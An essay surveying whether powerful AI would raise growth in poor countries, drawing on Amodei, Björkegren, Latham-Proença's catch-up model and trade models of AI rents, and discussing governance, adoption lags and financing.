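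In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson reject the idea that bad policy comes from bad advice, which they call the ignorance hypothesis. They argue that rulers often choose policies that keep their country poor because those policies keep them in power. For example, an overvalued currency makes imports cheap for city dwellers who might otherwise riot, and it lets rulers reward their friends with scarce import licences. The rulers may understand that this harms farmers and exporters.

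One of their cases comes close to testing Amodei's idea of an adviser smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. In 1957 newly independent Ghana hired W. Arthur Lewis, who later won the Nobel Prize for his work on development, as an economic adviser. Lewis objected to the prestige projects that the prime minister, Kwame Nkrumah, wanted. Nkrumah answered that the advice might be sound economics, but that he was "a politician and must gamble on the future", a reason that would apply equally to a better economist's advice. Lewis left after little more than a year. The government later built factories in places that made no commercial sense but rewarded its supporters.

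Albert Schram's *The AI Development Fallacy* (2024), a reply to Amodei, raises a similar objection. Schram argues that technology is least able to solve entrenched political problems, and that powerful AI might help authoritarian rulers watch and repress their people. He also points to decades of failed plans by outside experts. One of his examples is structural adjustment, the economic reforms that the IMF and World Bank demanded in return for loans in the 1980s and 1990s. It supports his argument, since governments often agreed to reforms and then avoided them. But the Green Revolution, which he also cites, is a poor example because it greatly increased Asian harvests. Schram also attributes all 20 percentage points of growth to AI planning, when Amodei attributes only half to it. His central point still holds, though, because Amodei says almost nothing about how a development plan would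 overcome corruption.

Amodei's best hint is that AI might find "targeted interventions that get around the human constraints". China did something like this in the 1980s. The state kept its production quotas and fixed prices, but let farms and factories sell anything beyond the quota at market prices. Officials and firms that benefited from the plan kept what they had, so they had less reason to block the change. Lawrence Lau, Yingyi Qian and Gérard Roland called this "reform without losers" in a 2000 paper of that name. Designing such bargains takes intelligence, and an AI that could compare thousands of past reforms might be very good at it. An AI finance minister with this skill is more promising than one that simply knows the right interest rate. It would still need a ruler who wants growth, as China's leaders did by then, and a ruler who mainly wants to stay in office could use the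 same AI for that purpose.

Other tools against corruption are narrower. The World Bank describes one that Transparency International Ukraine built to find suspicious patterns in government purchasing and send citizens' complaints to law enforcement. Detection achieves little if the police and courts then do nothing.

### Too few people to work with

Even if a government is honest and wants the help, more intelligence may add less in a poor economy than in a rich one. Björkegren uses Amodei's idea of returns to intelligence to argue that those returns are lower where the resources that complement it are scarce. A poor country can rent computing power from abroad, but it can't as easily import reliable electricity, digital records or experienced staff.

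Björkegren gives most weight to the shortage of skilled workers. Fewer than 10% of workers in low- and middle-income countries do skilled knowledge work, as managers, technicians or professionals, compared with 41% in high-income countries. Firms in rich countries are adding AI to jobs that already exist. For example, an analyst who used to spend a day making slides now checks slides made by an AI. Poorer countries have fewer such jobs to add AI to. Björkegren also says that assigning millions of data scientists to small farms would probably not help much, because farming "is constrained elsewhere". A farmer who can't afford fertilizer, for instance, needs credit before data analysis can help.

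Wages offer mixed evidence on whether thinking is worth little in poor countries. A university degree raises earnings slightly more there than in rich countries, which suggests that employers do value thinking. But Björkegren notes that many educated people earn more by moving abroad, and that some who stay work on rich countries' problems in call centres and back offices. The pay of those who stay to do this work partly reflects what their skills are worth to foreign companies.

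A trial in Kenya gives more direct support. Researchers gave small business owners an AI adviser they could message. According to the World Bank, businesses that were already doing well improved, and those that were doing badly got worse. The weaker owners tended to follow generic advice even when it did not suit their business, while the stronger ones kept asking until they got something specific. The owner's judgement was therefore a complement to the AI's advice. But the adviser was also part of the problem, and a more capable AI might ask the right questions unprompted.

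Björkegren also sees ways in which poor countries could do better than his argument implies:

- If intelligence becomes thousands of times cheaper, people will use it on problems that never justified hiring anyone. A small furniture maker could get designs that once needed a team of industrial engineers.
- AI that does whole jobs may suit poor countries better than AI that assists professionals. A shopkeeper with little schooling could ask for a complete marketing strategy. Someone with expertise would probably still have to check such systems, and he thinks only the better-off developing countries, such as Brazil and India, may have enough of these people.
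- Smaller professions can put up less resistance. Countries with few lawyers and accountants have fewer people whose income depends on keeping AI out. But looser laws also leave patients with little recourse when a medical AI makes a mistake.

Powerful AI as Amodei defines it would need much less supervision than the tools Björkegren mainly has in mind, so the shortage of knowledge workers may matter less than he thinks. The shortages of electricity, roads and credit would remain.

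### Amodei on India

Amodei returned to the 20% figure at the AI Impact Summit in India on 19 February 2026 (Business Today, 2026). He wondered whether AI could bring rich countries to about 10% growth, and said India was "one of the few places in the world" where he wondered about 20 or 25% (Outlook Business, *Benefits of AI to Be Bigger for Global South, India*, 2026). He admitted that this "sounds absurd". The IMF expects India to grow by 7.0% in 2026, already among the fastest rates of any major economy.

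The remark raises the top of the range but applies to far fewer people than the dream scenario, which covered the whole developing world. Amodei gave reasons specific to India, mainly its technical talent and its eagerness to adopt AI, and said the "base ingredients" were all there. These are complements in his sense of the word, and the poorest African countries have much less of them.

His 10% growth rate for rich countries also means that poor countries growing at 20 or 25% would catch up more slowly. At market exchange rates, the average American income is now about 32 times the average Indian one. After ten years of 10% growth in America, it would still be about 13 times as high if India grew at 20% a year, and about 9 times as high if India grew at 25%.

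## Would growth from AI spread to poor countries or leave them further behind?

Half of the 20% growth in Amodei's dream scenario would come from new technology spreading to poor countries by itself. His example is the mobile phone, which spread quickly through sub-Saharan Africa through market forces, without any help from charity. He also admits that automation could make development harder for countries that have not yet industrialised, and he leaves that problem to economists and policymakers. Several economists asked in 2026 whether growth from AI would reach poor countries, among them Björkegren, Lagakos and VanVuren (2026), in *Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?*

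Mobile phones spread easily to poor countries because a person can buy one out of their own earnings and use it where there are no telephone lines. Robots that weld car bodies spread less easily because they are useless without a car factory.

In a 2018 paper, the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri traced 25 technologies through 139 countries and found that new technologies now reach poor countries much sooner than they used to. The slowest countries got the internet about six years after the fastest, and mobile phones about eight years after. But countries differ more than they once did in how heavily they use a technology after it arrives. Non-Western countries use the average technology 47% as intensively as Western ones, and Comin and Mestieri attribute most of the divergence in incomes since the mid-1800s to this difference. The spread of mobile phones therefore suggests that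 AI will reach poor countries quickly, but it is little guide to how much their firms will produce with it.

### Ten years behind on the same curve

Rafael Latham-Proença makes grants at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, to speed up growth in poor countries. In *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), he models what would happen to those countries if AI made frontier economies grow very fast. He takes that premise from AI insiders and, in a footnote to the Effective Altruism Forum version, names Amodei as the clearest of them.

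He treats an economy as a long list of tasks, such as driving trucks, welding joints and filing taxes. Either people or machines do each one. If there are K machines and L workers, and machines do a share f of the tasks, total output Y is:

Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1−f))^(1−f)

If machines do 40% of the tasks, for example, the economy spreads its machines over that 40% and its workers over the other 60%. Every task is necessary, so as long as some still need people, each extra machine adds less than the one before. A factory with twice the robots and the same staff doesn't make twice as many cars. This bottleneck shrinks as f, the share of tasks machines do, rises. Once machines can do every task, including building more machines, growth can become very fast.

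Latham-Proença assumes that f rises along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the hardest tasks remain. In his central scenario the rise takes 15 years, and annual growth in frontier economies goes from 2% to 18%. He took the 18% from a simulation of a fully automated economy by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. Poor countries follow the same curve D years later.

He gives four reasons for this adoption lag:

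- **AI can do cognitive work first**, and rich economies contain more of it. Mali depends more on farming and mining.
- **Machines cost money.** Poor countries have less of it and pay higher interest.
- **Low wages make automation less worthwhile.** In his example, a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run. It saves money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000.
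- **Complements are scarcer**, from reliable electricity to skilled managers.

The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) supports the first reason. AI plays a material part in about 35% of automatable tasks in the poorest countries and more than 70% in the richest. The paper also supports the last reason, since more than half of the automatable tasks in low-income countries need only software that follows fixed rules. Such software has existed for decades, so a lack of AI can't be why firms there haven't used it.

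All but the first reason affect whether a machine is cheaper than a person, and Latham-Proença combines these into a rule for the length of the lag:

D = (years for machine costs to halve) × log₂(cost disadvantage)

The cost disadvantage is how many times higher the ratio of machine costs to labour costs is in the poor country. Its base-2 logarithm is the number of times machine costs must halve to overcome it. A tenfold disadvantage requires about 3.3 halvings, which take ten years at three years each. Wages in Seattle and Lilongwe differ more than thirtyfold, which would imply about 15 years. But in *Catch-up growth after AI* (2026), the technical note to the model, Latham-Proença notes that workers in poor countries usually also get less done in a year, so the cost of a finished task differs much less than wages do. He settles on ten years, which also matches Comin and Mestieri's six to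 eight years plus the few he adds for slower use after arrival.

### What ten years would cost

To find how much the delay lowers incomes, Latham-Proença compares two futures for the same poor countries. If they adopt AI at the same time as frontier economies, they reach the full boost to growth in year 15. The boost is 16 percentage points, the difference between 18% and the frontier's ordinary 2%. If they adopt ten years late, they reach the full boost in year 25, when immediate adoption would already have given them ten years of it. With continuous compounding, immediate adoption therefore makes incomes e^(0.16 × 10), or 4.95, times higher.

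Poor countries get much richer in the model despite the delay. With his central settings, average income in the developing world outside China rises from $4,200 to about $22,000 over the 25 years. It would reach about $7,800 without AI's boost and about $108,000 with immediate adoption. The ratio of frontier incomes to poor countries' incomes also grows, by a factor of about 4.4. The factor would be 4.95 if ordinary growth were the same in both, but he assumes it is half a percentage point a year faster in poor countries.

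The timing is a bigger problem for Amodei than the size of the gap. Poor countries get no boost in the first ten years of the wave of automation. If that wave began when powerful AI arrived, those years would be Amodei's entire forecast period, when his dream scenario has poor countries growing by 20% a year.

The income lost by delaying adoption depends heavily on how much of the economy machines take over. This table applies the model's equations to different assumptions and shows how many times higher incomes would be with immediate adoption than with delayed adoption, once both cases have received the full boost.

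| Share of human tasks automated | Frontier growth | 5-year lag | 10-year lag | 20-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18% | 2.2 | 5.0 | 25 |
| 75% | 12% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 8% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |

Latham-Proença himself calls his central number "too fragile for a literal bet".

### Is the lag too long or too short?

Most mainstream economists expect AI to add much less than 16 percentage points to growth, and official forecasts are also much lower. Latham-Proença replies that people who believed in AI have had a better record over the past five years than sceptics. His argument also holds at lower growth rates. The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas consider 4 to 5% a reasonable baseline for growth with AI. At 4.5%, a ten-year delay would still leave poor countries' incomes about 22% lower than immediate adoption would.

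His central scenario assumes that machines learn to do almost all physical work, from cooking to construction. He admits that his main point would matter much less if AI automated only cognitive work, because frontier growth would then level off much sooner and poor countries could specialise in making physical goods for export.

AI might also shorten the lag. A chemical plant in Nigeria that can't find enough chemical engineers could ask an AI instead. Latham-Proença hopes so, but doubts that this would outweigh the other obstacles. His own rule offers a stronger reason to expect a shorter lag. If machine costs halved every year instead of every three, the same tenfold disadvantage would mean a lag of 3.3 years, and immediate adoption would make incomes only 1.7 times higher. Amodei expects AI to fit decades of research into a few years, so costs could plausibly fall that fast in his scenario.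 But cheaper machines would do little for a factory without power, and if robots were scarce, high-wage countries would probably get them first.

The researcher Rasmus Andersen makes the opposite objection, that many countries never complete the curve. Mali's GDP per capita was roughly a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is now about a twenty-fifth. Much of the world still lacks reliable electricity, generations after rich countries got it. Latham-Proença agrees that giving every country the same eventual boost is probably too optimistic. The history of electricity suggests that Andersen is right about the poorest countries, while the fixed lag better fits a middle-income country with many factories, such as Vietnam.

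What happens after year 25 is also uncertain. In the model, the gap stops widening but never closes. It would close if growth in frontier economies slowed first, or if poor countries could copy the new ideas for free. Latham-Proença doesn't want to count on free copying, because in his scenario the gains come from machines that someone has to buy.

### Losing the usual route out of poverty

Andersen adds that the few countries that caught up used low wages to break into export markets and reinvested what they earned. Latham-Proença's *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* (2026) explains that exports mattered so much because they earn the dollars a country needs to buy foreign machines, put its firms in contact with demanding customers, and give those firms a much bigger market than the one at home. If robots make shirts more cheaply in Ohio than people do in Ethiopia,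 Ethiopia loses these benefits as well as the wages.

Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warn in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021) that AI could reverse what developing countries have gained from half a century of joining the world economy. AI tends to reduce the need for the labour and natural resources that many of these countries sell, and its winner-takes-all markets favour companies in rich countries. Latham-Proença is less worried about resources because he expects demand to grow for the minerals and energy that go into the new machines. He also expects demand for tourism to grow, but thinks few countries could support themselves on these industries.

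Many African governments had hoped to skip factories and export services instead. People in developing countries who work remotely for companies in rich ones earn two to four times what manufacturing pays, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies*. Tadepalli calls growth from exporting services "dead", because AI can do call-centre and back-office work. He also thinks people overrated it after India's success, which other countries might never have matched. Services sold domestically, such as transport and retail, are safer from AI. But transport needs goods to carry, so in his view it can't replace manufacturing.

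Poor countries would still gain as customers. In *AI meets trade* (2026), Filippucci, Gal and colleagues estimate that AI will raise annual growth in real income per person by 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points over the next decade in the OECD's mostly rich members and the G20's large economies. Countries that are slow to adopt AI benefit from cheaper imports, but they have to use AI themselves to stay competitive. The estimates leave out the poorest countries, which have the least to sell in return for those imports.

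### Equal wages, unequal incomes

The essay *What will AI do to global inequality* (2026) uses a trade model based on the Heckscher–Ohlin theory, in which countries export goods that rely on what they have in abundance. Bangladesh has many workers without much formal education, so it exports T-shirts, while Taiwan has many engineers, so it exports microchips. Trade pushes wages for workers with similar skills towards the same level everywhere. In the model, the rich "North" has higher average wages than the poor "South" only because more of its workers are skilled.

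AI then replaces skilled workers but not unskilled ones. Skilled labour becomes plentiful, so skilled wages fall. Unskilled workers earn more because their labour complements skilled labour. In the extreme case, both groups earn the same, and the difference in average wages between North and South disappears.

Incomes diverge anyway, because money that used to go to skilled workers now goes to the owners of AI models, chips, data centres and energy. In the model, 80% of these AI rents go to the North and 20% to the South. Since about 80% of people live in the South, rents per head are 16 times as high in the North. The South would have to receive about two-thirds of the rents to keep AI from widening the income gap. That is less than its 80% share of the population because the change in wages favours it. The South now owns a low single-digit percentage of the world's AI capital. As in Latham-Proença's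 model, it probably still gets richer in absolute terms.

The essay acknowledges the model's limits. Differences in skill explain only about half of the income gaps between countries. The model also leaves out growth and investment, so it can't show a country moving from making T-shirts to making microchips. And if AI helps skilled workers instead of replacing them, their pay rises and rich countries pull further ahead on wages too.

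The model also depends on AI companies being able to charge well above their costs. If competition pushed prices down to little more than the cost of electricity, most of the gain would go to users, including those in poor countries, and there would be little excess profit for owners to collect. The essay assumes this won't happen. That assumption is reasonable for advanced chips, which few companies can make, but less certain for AI models, which more companies can build.

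The good news about wages would no longer apply if robots could do physical work. In a 2022 paper, Cristian Alonso and colleagues model robots that replace unskilled workers, and find that rich and poor countries diverge. This fits Latham-Proença's concession about physical work. Workers in poor countries are in a fairly strong position while AI can only do computer work, but they could lose it when capable robots become cheap. A country that wants to use its workers' earnings to build up savings or factories may have only until then to do it.

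### Data centres in Africa

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised much of this problem with Amodei. Patel said that poor countries catch up when their underused workers get capital and know-how from abroad, and that this stops working if labour no longer limits production. He asked whether the hope was to rely on philanthropy from whoever gets rich from AI.

Amodei answered that philanthropy should play some role but that growth is "always better and stronger if we can make it endogenous", meaning from within the country. He suggested building data centres in Africa, as long as China doesn't own them, and AI-driven drug companies in the developing world. He said that people will still help start such companies and supervise the AI during the transition, and that some of them should be in poor countries.

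Data centres are a weak way for a poor country to generate its own growth. *What will AI do to global inequality* notes that a foreign company that builds one pays the host country for land and electricity. Those payments stay much the same however valuable AI becomes, while the larger profits, on chips and models, go to owners abroad. A data centre also employs few people once it is running, and it may compete with homes and factories for power. The host would gain more if it owned a share, or used the deal to get power plants that also supplied its own firms. Amodei ruled out Chinese owners but did not say whether Africans should own a share.

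Drug companies are the better idea, because a firm founded in Lagos or Nairobi could own its patents and might work on diseases that foreign companies neglect. It would still need laboratories and money, and if the money came from investors in California, most of the profit would go there. Even a successful drug industry would employ only a tiny share of the millions of young Africans who start looking for work each year. The supervising jobs would be temporary, since Amodei expects people to have a role "during the transition".

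In his interview with Patel, Amodei was more worried about poor countries than his phone example implies. He said that markets don't function in the developing world, and that getting medicines to people there "won't happen on its own". He also said that growth will come easily with powerful AI, but that distributing the wealth and benefits will be hard. If so, his proposals should cover who will own the data centres and companies.

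### Buying the machines

In an October 2026 essay, Latham-Proença argues that poor countries should respond to the same problem by helping their firms acquire as many AI-equipped machines as possible. He contrasts this with setting up a national fund to buy shares in AI companies, leaving everything to the market, or sending workers abroad to earn money for their families. He wants governments to find and remove whatever stops firms from investing in technology. Investment would then raise incomes, which would pay for more investment.

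Shares in AI companies would pay a country even if its own firms never learned to use AI. But to reach the two-thirds threshold in the trade model, poor countries would have to buy most of the world's AI industry, which they can't afford. A crop-spraying drone is cheaper and helps produce food as well as profit. Tadepalli calls buying such machines the most optimistic strategy and adds that a country can import them much faster than it can educate a generation. It will still need people who can run them. In an IMF working paper, *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) advise poor countries to invest in workers' ability to learn and adapt, and to make AI cheaper to learn and put into practice instead of just widening access.

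Raising money is the hardest part. Latham-Proença expects investors to move capital to frontier economies, where returns will be higher, so poor countries would have to pay more to borrow just when they need the machines. They could instead raise the money at home. East Asian governments did this by paying savers very low interest so that firms could borrow cheaply, but a country where most people save almost nothing can't raise much that way.

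Tadepalli fears that higher interest rates could cause a debt crisis before any of this begins. A government that owes 70% of GDP and pays three percentage points more in interest eventually spends an extra 2.1% of GDP a year on its debt. Some governments would probably default. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, also warns that existing debts leave little room for expensive AI policies. He recommends better governance, so that businesses can put AI to productive use. Better governance costs less than those policies, but the record of economic advice in poor countries shows that it is no easier to achieve.

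Even if the machines arrive and the economy grows, most people might get little of the new income. When a country grew by sewing clothes, much of the new income went to workers as wages, so the government had less need to redistribute it. If machines do the work, the income goes to their owners unless the government taxes it. Tadepalli is fairly confident that the United States would share such gains adequately, but much less confident that developing countries would. He also worries that rulers who no longer need workers will have less reason to educate them or treat them well.

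Oil and diamonds are a rough precedent because both bring in a lot of money without employing many people. Oil made Equatorial Guinea one of the richest countries in Africa per head, but much of its population stayed poor. Botswana spent a large part of its diamond income on schools, clinics and roads.
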